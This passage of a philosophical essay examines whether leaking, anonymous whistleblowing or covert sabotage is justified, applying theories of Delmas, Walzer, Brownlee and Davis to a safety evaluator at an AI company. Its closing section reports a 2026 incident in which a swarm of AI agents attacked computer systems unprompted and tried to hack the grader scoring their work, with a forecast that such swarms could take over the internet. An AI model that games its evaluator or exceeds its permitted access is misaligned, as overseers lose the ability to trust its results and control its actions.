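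- The subject condition: the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The act condition: the whistleblower has generally tried lawful ways of making the information public first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- The condition of minimising harm: she takes serious precautions, which include editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

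Delmas treats these as constraints that hold other things being equal, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. A leak that falls short on one of them may therefore still be justified if it does enough good.

The subject condition covers more than crime. The material Chelsea Manning leaked, for example, included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping a count was not wrong, but the White House had denied having one. Public officials' extramarital affairs, by contrast, deserve much less exposure, if any.

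One objection is that the condition requires the leaker to decide which secrets are legitimate, a decision that voters have given to the government. Delmas answers that citizens keep the right to judge whether a law deserves obedience. She adds that past whistleblowers have responded to concealment that almost everyone would find objectionable, and that the risk from deluded whistleblowers is "next to null" if they satisfy the other two conditions.

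That is too optimistic, because an employee who misunderstands a legitimate programme can complain to everyone available without success, edit the files carefully and still expose something that should have stayed secret. Trying lawful channels gives others a chance to correct her, but she may not believe them. Past cases are also a biased sample, since philosophers mostly discuss leaks that revealed something important.

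### Snowden, Manning and Drake

Delmas argues that Snowden satisfied the subject condition whether or not the surveillance was lawful. Two federal judges disagreed about its legality, but the public should have known that the programme existed. She cites the national debate that followed as evidence that the leak served democracy.

The act condition is harder for him to meet, since by her account he did not try to complain to his superiors. She excuses this because of what had happened to four earlier whistleblowers at the National Security Agency. One was Thomas Drake, who took his concerns about domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. Years later he gave unclassified material to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but they dropped those charges shortly before trial, and he pleaded guilty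 to a misdemeanour.

Drake is not strictly a government whistleblower in Delmas's sense, because he did not leak classified documents. She uses his case as evidence about the lawful route. His complaints failed to inform the public, so Snowden had reason to think that complaining would be useless. Drake's prosecution shows that the route was also dangerous, which is a separate point because a dangerous complaint may still work. Delmas connects the two by saying that Snowden had solid reasons to expect arrest before he could warn anyone.

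She calls Snowden's handling of the files "quite exemplary", because he worked with experienced journalists who edited them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, approves of Snowden's choice of the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. But he also gave information to the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and Walzer says Snowden had no reason to believe it was committed to democratic decision-making in the United States.

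Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, found that the Iraqi police had detained fifteen people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature. She had it translated and discovered that it described corruption in the prime minister's government. Her superior told her to drop the matter. She tried to contact the *New York Times* without success, then gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents, including a video of an American helicopter attack on unarmed civilians in Baghdad. A military court acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her on twenty other counts and sentenced her to 35 years.

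Delmas treats the complaint about the detentions as a sign that Manning tried in good faith to meet the act condition. She judges Manning more harshly on harm, since the 250,000 diplomatic cables in the leak identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. In her view, Manning and WikiLeaks should have sorted and edited the cables, but she concludes that this failure may weaken the justification for the leak without destroying it, because the public learned so much.

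Delmas's verdict is generous. A complaint about fifteen detainees doesn't show whether lawful channels would have worked for hundreds of thousands of unrelated documents, and no one person could have read them all to check whether the public needed them. Her conditions support a good defence of releasing the helicopter video, but the video's value doesn't justify releasing most of the cables, which need a separate defence.

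### The costs of giving a name

None of these three stayed anonymous. Delmas briefly discusses people who did, again using the FBI burglars and "Deep Throat" as examples. The burglars, who acted in 1971 as the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, exposed COINTELPRO, the bureau's programme of spying on dissidents, and hid their identities for forty years. "Deep Throat", the *Washington Post*'s Watergate source, was the senior FBI official Mark Felt, and the public did not learn his name for more than thirty years.

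Delmas defends anonymous whistleblowing against the criticism that anonymity makes people suspect the whistleblower's motives and obscures the message. She points out that whistleblowers face retaliation, the loss of a career, long imprisonment and harm to their families. She thinks Snowden would have been justified in staying anonymous, as the journalists who worked with him advised.

The legal scholar David Pozen reports in *The Leaky Leviathan* that, when he was writing, American prosecutors had brought only about a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in the country's history. That count is weak evidence about the risk to a junior analyst, because many of the people who disclose secrets in Washington are senior officials whose superiors tolerate or even want the disclosure. It also excludes dismissal and harassment.

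The harm that named whistleblowers face is a good reason not to demand a name, but it does not show that suspicion of an unnamed source is mistaken. Elsewhere in the article, Delmas offers Snowden's exile as proof of his sincerity, and an anonymous leaker cannot offer such proof. In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro propose that a whistleblower's intent is acceptable if she expects to risk more harm to herself than she stands to gain. Anonymity also makes this test harder to pass, because it reduces the risk. They still prefer an anonymous disclosure to silence when it serves the public interest and comes with proper evidence.

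Philosophers had discussed anonymity in ordinary workplaces long before Snowden. Frederick Elliston's *Anonymity and whistleblowing* (1982) asks whether employees may expose an employer's wrongdoing while hiding who they are. Elliston distinguishes anonymity from both secrecy and privacy. Kumar and Santoro list him among the defenders of a right to anonymity.

In *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing*, James Rocha and Edward Song (2012) go further and use anonymity to argue for a stronger duty. They answer the common objection that whistleblowing is too dangerous to be obligatory by arguing that an employee can avoid much of the danger if she goes anonymously to someone able to act, without first telling her superiors. If the burden is lighter, the duty to prevent severe harm applies more often.

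Rocha and Song's argument depends on how well anonymity protects people. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* warns that managers can often identify a source from the details of a disclosure, because few employees do the work it describes. Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 records about the taxi company Uber, said in a webinar reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that companies now watch their employees intensely. So anonymity reduces the burden of whistleblowing less than Rocha and Song need to justify a demanding duty, although it may still be safer than relying on official protection. The whistleblowing researcher Brian Martin thinks it is, because legal protection often fails.

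Rocha and Song also expose a tension in Delmas's position. Her act condition requires the whistleblower to complain before leaking, but an employee who complains and then leaks anonymously will be the first suspect. Delmas waives the condition when complaining would be useless or counterproductive. If a complaint counts as counterproductive whenever it would later reveal the leaker's identity, the waiver protects anonymity, but leakers will then more often skip the complaint, which might have led a colleague to explain their mistake.

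### Private judgement and public authority

Sagar's main objection applies to named and anonymous leakers alike. When someone discloses a state secret without permission, a private person decides a matter of national security without being elected, or appointed by an elected official, to do so. In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he says this "violates the democratic ideal" that such decisions belong to people or institutions whom citizens have endorsed, directly or indirectly.

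Sagar opposes some leaks but defends others. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that legislators and judges cannot reliably check the executive, because they lack the information to judge its claims about secrecy and so tend to defer to them. He concludes that abuses come to light mainly through leaks. According to a review by the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood (2014), Sagar thinks a leak is justified if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, is as limited as possible and comes from someone who gives their name. He does not require a name when the wrongdoing is gross, as with the abuse at Abu Ghraib, because that would deter even well-meaning officials from exposing it.

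So Sagar and Delmas disagree mostly about disputed policies. Delmas would allow an anonymous leak about a programme that is arguably lawful but that the public ought to debate. Sagar would allow a leak only if it exposed an abuse of authority, and would require leakers to identify themselves unless the wrongdoing was gross.

Delmas has support from writers who doubt that the official process is as democratic as Sagar's objection implies. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, points out that the politicians who supervise intelligence agencies also work in secret, so voters cannot judge how well they do it. He cites investigators who found in the 1970s that some departments had wrongly classified more than 90 per cent of their information. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012 a review panel within the executive branch overturned agencies' classification decisions completely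 in 27 per cent of the cases it considered and partly in another 41 per cent.

Those figures cover only the decisions that reached the panel, so they do not give the error rate for all secrets, but they are good evidence that classification is often a mistake. As Aftergood recognizes, they also weaken the case for leaking, because an official body corrected many of the mistakes without anyone breaking the law.

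Kumar and Santoro reply to Sagar that a whistleblower who presents evidence of wrongdoing appeals to the citizens, from whom officials derive their authority. This reply is persuasive when officials hid a policy from the people who were supposed to authorise it. The philosopher Eric Boot notes in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (2019) that people may reasonably disagree about whether mass surveillance is a good policy, but if the wrong was denying them any debate about it, their disagreement is no argument against disclosure.

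Boot also identifies a weakness in Delmas's comparison of whistleblowing to civil disobedience. Civil disobedients leave it to the authorities to change the decision they are protesting against, whereas a whistleblower's protest itself reverses the decision to keep something secret. After a leak, the public can still choose whether to keep a surveillance programme, but it cannot make the programme secret again. Sagar's objection is therefore strongest where secrecy was essential to a policy that citizens would have approved.

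### Who judges the leak

Walzer accepts that the whistleblower takes this decision without authority, and concludes that she is gambling on her fellow citizens' approval. Her act "can be justified only after the fact", if most people who are paying attention agree that they should have known about the operation and would have rejected it. He does not require a majority vote. He compares her unfavourably with officials, who have advisers and colleagues to help them think about consequences. A whistleblower usually worries alone, and the public cannot know whether she is "a good worrier".

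He distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers, whom he defines as anonymous. To count as a civil disobedient, a whistleblower must first try to convince a superior, then act under her own name and give documents only to people she can reasonably trust. He wants her to be named partly because a named whistleblower loses her access to secrets and so can usually act only once, while a concealed leaker can go on for years. He also thinks the courts should punish her, because fear of punishment makes people think hard, but that the punishment should be milder the worse the wrong she exposed.

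Walzer's view describes the whistleblower's political position well, but it is little help to her before she leaks, because she can only guess how people will react to information they do not yet have. His view also makes the justification of a leak depend partly on whether the public cares. If a leak proves that the army tortured prisoners from an unpopular minority and most attentive citizens do not care, it seems better to say that those citizens judged badly than that the leaker did.

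Boot avoids this by asking what the leaker could reasonably have believed. He wants courts to recognise a public interest defence, which would let a whistleblower argue that disclosure did more good than harm. He defines the public interest as the conditions everyone needs to pursue their own plans, such as security, human rights and the rule of law. The whistleblower must have believed that her leak served those conditions on balance, and a reasonable person in her position must have been able to believe it too. If she fails that test, she has no defence. If she passes it but neglected lawful channels or took too little care to limit the harm, the court would probably reduce her sentence instead of acquitting her.

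Boot accepts that this will sometimes protect people who were wrong, but he thinks frightening others into silence would be worse. Delmas recommends a similar defence. Adopting it would weaken her argument for anonymity, because whistleblowers who could expect a fair hearing would have less to fear from giving their names.

### Motives and missing documents

Boot mentions that resentment at missing a promotion may have influenced Felt, and argues that this would not matter because the public needed to know about Watergate. He is right about the value of the information. But readers who do not know about a grudge cannot allow for it when they decide how much of a source's story to believe.

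Authentic documents reduce this problem, because a memo's authenticity does not depend on the leaker's motives. But they do not remove it, because the source also chooses which documents to leak. A genuine memo recording a safety warning can mislead readers if the source leaves out the reply, written a week later, that explains how engineers fixed the fault.

Sagar thinks selective disclosure has done great damage. He says leaks of chosen secrets helped bring about the American interventions in Vietnam and Iraq, and he fears a public life shaped by "a battle of leaks and counterleaks". The Monkey Cage's *Trump says that classified leaks are devastating America* (2017) made a similar point about the sources of leaks on contacts between Donald Trump's associates and Russian officers. Some commentators saw public-spirited officials exposing wrongdoing, while others saw a campaign to sabotage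 the president. Outsiders had only part of the information and could not easily tell which was right without an investigation.

As Pozen describes in an account of Washington, governments sometimes "plant" classified information by giving it to reporters while pretending that it has leaked. Readers who mistake a plant for a leak may think the government wanted to hide something that it actually wanted them to believe. Checking a planted document's authenticity will not reveal this deception, because the document can be genuine.

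### What editors can check

Besides authenticating a document, a responsible editor can ask the accused organisation for its side, look for other sources, and ask experts what is missing. She can also investigate the source. Felt was anonymous to the public but not to Bob Woodward, the *Post* reporter who met him, so Woodward could consider what Felt was in a position to know and why he might be talking. The FBI burglars gave reporters no names, so reporters had to rely on the files.

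*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an experiment in which anonymous whistleblowers seemed less credible than named ones if they could only send a report. When investigators could exchange messages with them, there was no statistically significant difference. The experiment measured how credible the sources seemed, not whether they told the truth, but it suggests that much of the distrust of anonymous sources comes from being unable to question them. A secure channel can partly solve this problem by letting sources answer questions without giving their names.

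Editing also helps limit harm. Boot recommends that whistleblowers work with established media, which can publish only what is needed to reveal the wrong. An unsuitable recipient can cause harm that the leaker took care to avoid. Walzer thinks WikiLeaks was the wrong intermediary for Manning because its directors had narrowly partisan and personal aims.

The reply is therefore fairly strong against the complaint that nobody can check an anonymous source, but weaker against the complaint that the source chooses which documents to leak. An editor can find a missing document only if someone else has it or the organisation is willing to release it, and the organisation may be unable to defend itself without revealing more secrets. In that case, a fair editor should say what she could not establish or hold the story back.

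Involving an editor does not answer Sagar's objection about authority, because the editor is a private person too. *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (Ceva and Mokrosinska, 2022) rejects the popular idea that the press acts as the people's agent. Citizens do not appoint newspapers and cannot hold them to account as they might an agent. Most newspapers are businesses free to pursue their own interests. Ceva and Mokrosinska borrow Ronald Dworkin's example that nobody could have sued the *New York Times* for failing the public if it had decided not to publish the Pentagon Papers. Journalists write and enforce their own codes of ethics, whereas the state regulates doctors and lawyers. Sagar finds it hard to identify a news organisation that has suffered meaningful consequences for publishing a reckless leak.

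It is still better for a leaker to go through an editor than to act alone. An editor has usually seen other leaks, has no personal grievance against the leaker's boss, and puts her newspaper's name on the story, so readers have someone to blame if it is wrong. But she also has an interest in publishing, since dramatic leaks sell newspapers. Her approval is best understood as a second opinion. It makes a mistaken disclosure less likely, but it doesn't give anyone a democratic mandate to disclose.

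## Whether arguments about resisting the state apply to a private company

The theories in the last three sections mostly concern people who defy a state or its officials. An AI company is a private business, and much of what it hides is secret only because a manager decided to keep it secret. Delmas thinks that leaking a state secret is presumptively wrong because it interferes with how citizens have together decided to allocate power. Nobody elected the manager, so an employee who exposes a company's secrets seems to need less justification than someone who leaks a state's.

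Delmas leaves corporate whistleblowing out of her definition mainly because, by her account, corporate whistleblowers usually report to the authorities by lawful routes, whereas government whistleblowers take classified files and pass them to the public. Her reason is not that companies deserve more protection than states. She does not discuss someone who takes a company's files and secretly gives them to a newspaper, so any verdict on that person is an inference from her argument.

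### Secrets that no voter authorised

Boot bases the democratic objection to leaking on the work of the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who sees a legislature's acts as "the pooled exercises of the political rights of all the citizens". On this view, someone who discloses a state secret gives herself a larger say than everyone else.

A company's directors answer to shareholders, and people who would suffer in an accident have no vote unless they own shares. When the directors keep a test result confidential, they are therefore not exercising anyone's political rights, and an employee who overrides them does not take away her fellow citizens' equal say.

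Delmas also suggests that legitimacy comes in degrees, so the duty to respect an allocation of power is weaker where a government is less democratic. Her example is the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei, who published a list of children killed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake after the government failed to record the casualties. She does not think he needed a special justification, given China's lack of legitimacy. If democratic origin were all that mattered, the duty to respect a company's secrets would be even weaker than the duty to respect the Chinese government's.

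A company's lack of a democratic mandate removes one objection to leaking its secrets but leaves the others in place. The company does not claim to rule the people from whom it hides things, and it can have good reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with democracy. For example, it may have spent years on research that a rival could copy in a week.

### The laws that protect companies

One of those other objections is also based on democratic authority. Legislatures enacted the laws on trade secrets, and they can change the rules under which courts enforce contracts. An employee who breaks these laws defies a public decision, even if the secret belongs to a private company.

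However, the public decision to protect trade secrets is much less specific than the decision to protect state secrets. When officials classify a document, people who answer to voters have decided that the public should not see it. Trade-secret law lets each business choose which valuable information to protect. A company employee who leaks a document still needs a justification for breaking a general rule, but she does not overrule a public judgement about that particular document.

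Delmas mentions that two American laws, the False Claims Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, reward corporate whistleblowers with a share of the money they help the government save. Bradley Birkenfeld, a wealth manager who reported financial misconduct at a Swiss bank, received $104 million. These rewards show that legislators did not mean company secrecy to cover everything. They are for helping the authorities, however, so they do not establish that an employee may go to the press.

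The democratic objection is stronger when a legislature has considered the kind of information being leaked. Suppose a statute requires AI companies to publish their safety results but lets them withhold technical details that would help someone build a weapon. An employee who leaks those details overrides the decision of elected representatives to let companies withhold them. But California prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the evaluator's company has made such a statement, exposing it would uphold a democratic decision.

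### What employees have agreed to

In one respect, company staff have a clearer obligation than citizens. Most people are born into a state and never agree to obey it, so philosophers look for other grounds for political obligation. The evaluator chose to sign a contract and has accepted a salary under it. Delmas reports that on most accounts of professional ethics, the demands of a job are morally binding as long as the institution has some value. An AI company whose products help people do useful work would normally meet that condition.

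How much the contract binds an employee depends on what she agreed to. A reasonable person who signs a confidentiality agreement expects to keep research and business plans from competitors, not to help the company mislead the public about biological weapons. She has therefore not knowingly promised to stay silent about such deception. Even an explicit promise to conceal such a danger would do little to bind her, for the reasons Delmas gives about promises to gangsters.

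Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe a company anything beyond the contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* reports that many business ethicists believe in a pro tanto duty of loyalty to one's firm. Ronald Duska, among others, thinks employment is only an exchange of money for labour and so creates no such duty. His view fits American practice, where most employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason. But it gives a covert resister only limited support, because even a purely commercial exchange has terms, and an employee who is paid for careful work and secretly does something else breaks them.

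Covert resistance can also wrong the resister's colleagues. An engineer may use the evaluator's results to decide which safeguards to build, and he relies on her to report them honestly. If she secretly works against the company, she deceives him too, even though he may share her worries. He may also come under suspicion if the company investigates. Citizens seldom depend on one another this directly, so the objection is stronger against covert resistance inside a company than against most resistance to a state.

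### Resignation as an alternative

Leaving a country usually means giving up a home and perhaps a language, but a skilled AI engineer can often leave her company for another well-paid job. Resigning lets her stop helping the company openly and without deceiving anyone. If she explains her resignation publicly, it can also give other people a reason to take notice.

An employee who resigns can avoid taking part in a wrong, but resigning is a poor way to protect other people from it. She is still bound by confidentiality, so she may be unable to warn the public about what worried her, and the company can give her work to someone who asks fewer questions.

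*Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) offers a way to avoid this choice. Writers have often treated whistleblowing as an individual's last resort and justified it with arguments borrowed from civil disobedience. The article argues that it can also be an ordinary practice within an institution. In a company that worked this way, an employee could stay and object openly.

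Where no such practice exists, an employee still has to justify staying to resist secretly, because she could leave instead. She needs a reason to think secret resistance will do more good than objecting openly or resigning with an explanation, and that reason must be strong enough to outweigh the deception.

### Walzer on companies as governments

Some philosophers think companies resemble governments more than the language of contracts suggests. Michael Walzer, who argued in a later essay on leaks that whistleblowers must give their names, made the comparison in *Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority* (1969). His main example was the sit-down strikes by American car workers in 1936 and 1937.

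In a sit-down strike, workers stop work but stay in the factory, so the employer cannot bring in replacements. Between 1936 and 1939, American workers held 583 sit-downs that lasted at least a day. The Wagner Act of 1935 had given them the right to form unions and bargain collectively, but many employers refused to comply. Many strikers therefore believed they were enforcing the law, although they were occupying someone else's property.

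Walzer argued that liberal theories of civil disobedience assume a democracy, and that General Motors was not run as one. Workers had no say in how managers used their great power over them. He thought the strikers were therefore in a similar position to people who protest illegally under an authoritarian government. They were challenging a corporate authority that the democratic state protected, not the state itself. On this view, people who generally owe obedience to a state's laws can still be justified in breaking those that protect a private autocracy.

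He did not think this excused everything. The strikers' conduct counted as civil because conditions at work were repressive and the strikers had already tried formal channels. They also proposed changes to how the company made decisions, which showed that their aims were democratic. They kept coercion to a minimum and repeatedly offered to negotiate. The US Supreme Court took a harsher view of the tactic in *National Labor Relations Board v. Fansteel* (1939), treating a sit-down as a violent seizure of property and holding that the employer did not have to take the strikers back.

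The car workers acted openly. About three weeks into the strike at Flint, Michigan, The New Republic's *The Sit-Down* (1937) reported that the sit-down tactic was the only issue preventing a meeting between the heads of General Motors and the leaders of the United Automobile Workers. The company knew who had occupied its plants and who spoke for the strikers. Organisers had good reason to plan in private because the company had spent heavily on spies, but the strike was public once it began.

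Walzer's conditions largely depend on this openness. A company cannot negotiate with someone whose resistance it has not noticed, and an engineer who disguises sabotage as a fault has not proposed a better way to make decisions. His essay therefore supports an unlawful but open occupation by AI company staff much more strongly than covert resistance.

The essay does help explain why pressure on a company may be easier to justify than pressure on voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lefkowitz and Brownlee hold that civil disobedients should persuade their opponents, not coerce them. That makes sense when the opponents are fellow citizens with an equal right to decide. But imposing costs is a normal part of bargaining between a company and its staff, and strikes do it lawfully. Strikers say what they want, though, so the employer can end the strike by agreeing. An employee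 who secretly works slowly imposes a cost that the company cannot end by bargaining.

AI company staff also differ from the car workers in what they are resisting. The car workers wanted a say over the power that managers held over them, and during the Depression few could easily find other jobs. A sought-after AI researcher is much less subject to her employer's power. She usually objects that the company endangers the public, who also have no vote in how it is run and cannot escape the risk by changing jobs. Walzer's argument arguably applies more strongly to the public than to her, but it supports giving the public a say. A leak may help to do that, whereas an employee who secretly delays a product makes the decision for the public.

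### Brownlee on the responsibilities behind a role

In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Brownlee argues that the responsibilities behind an office normally outrank its formal rules. Her argument applies to company jobs as readily as to public ones. A lifeguard's rules may tell him to stay on his own stretch of beach, but lifeguards are there to stop people drowning. If a child is drowning just beyond the boundary, following the rule defeats its purpose. Delmas adds that unquestioning obedience to formal roles has been dangerous in the past, which is a reason to doubt that the rules should normally come first.

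The evaluator's formal rules require her to keep test results confidential, but her role is to find out whether a model is dangerous so that someone can act on the answer. If the company has suppressed a result, Brownlee's argument gives her a strong reason to make sure it reaches someone who will act. A payroll clerk who overhears the result may have a general duty to prevent harm, but his role doesn't make the result his responsibility.

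A defender of the company could say that an evaluator who has informed her managers has done her job. Whether that is true depends on what evaluators are for. A factory doctor reports to the factory's owners, but few people would think she had done her job if the owners ignored her warning and workers went on breathing poison. If a company cites its evaluators' work to assure the public that a model is safe, it is reasonable to think the evaluators have some responsibility to the public too.

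Brownlee's argument supports an evaluator who discloses a true result, but it counts against deliberate slow work and sabotage. An evaluator who invents reasons for delay, or tampers with the systems she is supposed to test, breaks the formal rules and also betrays the role behind them, because that role exists to provide honest testing.

She still has these responsibilities while she stays, even though she could leave. Because she keeps the role by choice, it is harder for her to say that the company left her no option but to follow its rules. After she resigns, most of the responsibilities pass to someone else, although she may still have to share what she has learned.

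### Davis on complicity

The usual account of when whistleblowing is a duty starts from preventing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard De George's version, in which an employee may blow the whistle when doing so will prevent harm to society. Whether she has a duty to do so depends on how likely she is to succeed and what she stands to lose.

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that this theory does not fit actual whistleblowers, who often bear far heavier burdens than a duty to prevent harm would normally impose. Some expose wrongs that have not harmed anyone, and many fail to prevent any harm. Davis tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose testimony to the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger's explosion came too late to save the crew. Defenders of the older theory reply that Davis has misunderstood it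 and misread some of the cases.

Davis argues instead that whistleblowers have a duty to stop being complicit in a wrong. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an employee must speak if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work "will contribute" to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. This explains why Boisjoly's testimony mattered even though it came too late, and why insiders have duties that equally well-informed outsiders do not.

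If the company's safety report is false, the evaluator fits Davis's theory closely. The public will trust the report partly because people like her did the tests, so if she stays silent, her honest work will help deceive them. A recruiter at the same company contributes far less to the deception. Davis's duty is to reveal, so the theory doesn't directly support sabotage. It seems compatible with an anonymous leak, which also makes the information public, though an anonymous leaker who stays in her job may keep contributing to other wrongs.

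The theory is awkward to apply to staff who can easily leave. If the problem is that an employee's future work will contribute to a wrong, she can solve it by resigning without telling anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find it counterintuitive that Davis's account, which covers only current insiders, excludes Snowden and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

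It would be better to say that the duty is tied to the work the evaluator has done. Her tests will remain in the company's report after she resigns, and they will mislead people just as much as if she had stayed. Resigning therefore ends her complicity in what the company does next, but not in a deception that depends on her past work.

### Staff who benefit from a harmful scheme

Well-paid employees also profit from what they may want to resist, so Delmas's fairness argument is relevant. In *Political Resistance*, Delmas (2014) derives the duty to resist by ruling out the alternatives of leaving the unjust scheme or compensating its victims.

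To apply this to an AI company, one must first identify what is unfair. Plausibly, it is that staff receive high salaries and shares while people who never agreed to the arrangement bear much of the danger. That could be unfair even if no accident happened. But those people may also benefit from the company's products, which makes the case less clear than segregation, where one group's advantages depended on another's subordination.

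The argument by elimination is also weaker for a company, because an employee can leave by finding another job, whereas leaving a segregated society meant emigrating. An employee who resigns and gives away her shares has largely stopped benefiting. Compensation is still difficult because nobody can identify the victims of an accident that has not happened, which is a different reason from the one Delmas had in mind. Wealthy staff who can easily change jobs therefore have a duty of fairness to do something, but they can often fulfil it by leaving.

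If these employees stay, their wealth is a reason to resist openly, though it doesn't remove the argument for anonymity. Delmas defends anonymity because named whistleblowers often suffer terribly. Someone with savings and other job offers can survive dismissal more easily, but may still be unable to afford a lawsuit. When Tyler Shultz told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products, the company's lawyers pursued him and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delmas's advice to resist collectively also suits well-paid staff, because senior researchers who object together are harder to dismiss or sue than one who objects alone.

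### Which arguments carry over

Brennan's theory needs the least adjustment to apply to a private company. His moral parity thesis says that people may resist officials in the ways they may already resist private wrongdoers, so the thesis is unnecessary when the wrongdoer is a private company. The ordinary rules for defending others already apply. They require, among other things, that the danger be imminent and that there be no good alternative, and an employee who can resign, object or call a regulator will often have a good alternative.

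Delmas's Samaritan duty, one of her four grounds for resistance, also applies to companies, since it depends on people being in danger and not on who endangers them. Lai's argument applies only in part. He shows that the reasons for obeying the law can sometimes support breaking it secretly, which is relevant to an employee who breaks trade-secret law. But his argument may not apply to an employee who only breaches her contract, because she has broken a promise, and a reason to break a law is not necessarily a reason to break a promise.

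The liberal objection that a covert resister overrules the majority is much weaker when the target is a private company, except where the legislature has settled the matter, but the worry about unaccountable private judgement remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that George Brenkert opposes encouraging companies to solve social problems, because citizens then leave to private organisations what they ought to decide together. The same concern applies to a company that decides alone how much danger the public should face, and to a saboteur who secretly overrides that decision. Leaking evidence of the danger can give the public more say, so a company's private status strengthens the case for leaks more than the case for sabotage.

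### Companies that work for governments

Delmas's account of state secrets can cover people who work for private companies. Boot notes that Snowden worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, rather than the government. He was still a government whistleblower because the files he disclosed belonged to the state. An AI company employee who leaks classified information would likewise interfere with a democratic allocation of power, and would have to meet Delmas's three conditions for justified leaks. She might also have less legal protection than a civil servant, since American whistleblower laws did not cover employees of intelligence contractors when Delmas wrote in 2015.

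A government contract does not turn all of a company's secrets into state secrets. If a ministry buys the same model the company sells to everyone else, the internal test results still belong to the company, and no official has decided to keep them from citizens.

Sabotage of government work is harder to justify than sabotage of a commercial product. An engineer who secretly damages a national defence system comes close to doing what Lee condemns in traitors and spies, even if she does not want to help an enemy. Delmas's defence of political vigilantism would not cover the engineer, because she would be secretly removing part of the state's power rather than exposing the state's use of power to public challenge.

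Government work can also strengthen an employee's case for speaking. Suppose a ministry is about to buy the model the evaluator tested, and the company has hidden her result from the ministry too. Elected officials and their staff would then be making a public decision based on false information from a private company. By telling the ministry, she would help them make that decision properly. She would also have less reason to leak the result to a newspaper, unless the ministry ignored her or already knew.

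## Whether one employee can judge AI danger well enough to act in secret

An employee may owe her company very little and still be wrong about the danger. Delmas, Lai and Brennan permit secret lawbreaking only in response to a real wrong or threat, and their clearest cases involve ones that nobody seriously doubts. Unlike a farmer who hid a fugitive slave, an employee who acts in secret because she fears an AI catastrophe has to rely on a forecast, and the people who know most about AI disagree about what will happen.

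### Justice and policy

Rawls thought civil disobedience should oppose injustices that everyone could recognise. Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between justice and policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought anti-nuclear protest was unjustifiable to the extent that it rested on judgements of policy rather than fundamental principles of political morality. Supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence both wanted to prevent a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether keeping the missiles would prevent one. A protester who breaks the law over that question is acting on her own prediction over the majority's. By contrast, people could see that segregation denied citizens their rights without having to predict its consequences.

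Robert Goodin replied in 1987 that the distinction between policy and injustice is flimsy and theorists draw it arbitrarily. He thought disobedients should pursue the common good, which includes protesting against international and climate policies. Climate policy shows why the distinction is hard to draw. How fast a country should cut its emissions looks like a question of policy, because the answer depends on forecasts of temperatures and costs. But a country that keeps burning coal may flood the homes of people who never burned any, which looks like an injustice.

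Goodin is right that the subject of a dispute cannot settle whether people may break the law over it. Building a dangerous AI system could be both a policy mistake and an injustice to the people it endangers. Dworkin still has a point about predictions, because a protest that depends on a prediction can go wrong in more ways. Goodin was defending civil disobedience, which lets fellow citizens examine the prediction and reject it, so his argument does not show that anyone may act on the same prediction in secret.

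### Concealed wrongdoing and disputed forecasts

Employees of the same AI company can differ greatly in how much they need to predict. One who suspects that a safety report misstates an evaluator's result could largely settle the question from the company's own documents, without knowing how likely a biological attack is.

An engineer might work for an honest company that publishes accurate reports and obeys the law, yet believe that training its next model carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while his managers put the chance at one in a thousand. To be right, he must judge several things he can't learn entirely from the company's files: how quickly the model's abilities will grow, whether the safeguards will hold, how criminals and governments will respond, and what rival companies would do if his own stopped.

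Dworkin's caution fits the engineer's case much better than the evaluator's. Some cases will be mixed. For example, a company might hide its own alarming forecast, and an employee could expose the concealment without knowing whether the forecast was correct.

The evaluator also relies on a forecast if she does more than correct the record. To justify delaying the release, she must believe that the danger of releasing the model outweighs the downsides of delay. Her test result is evidence of what the model can do, but not of what people will do with it.

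### What experts disputed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

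His proposals were more moderate than his forecast might suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argued that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it.

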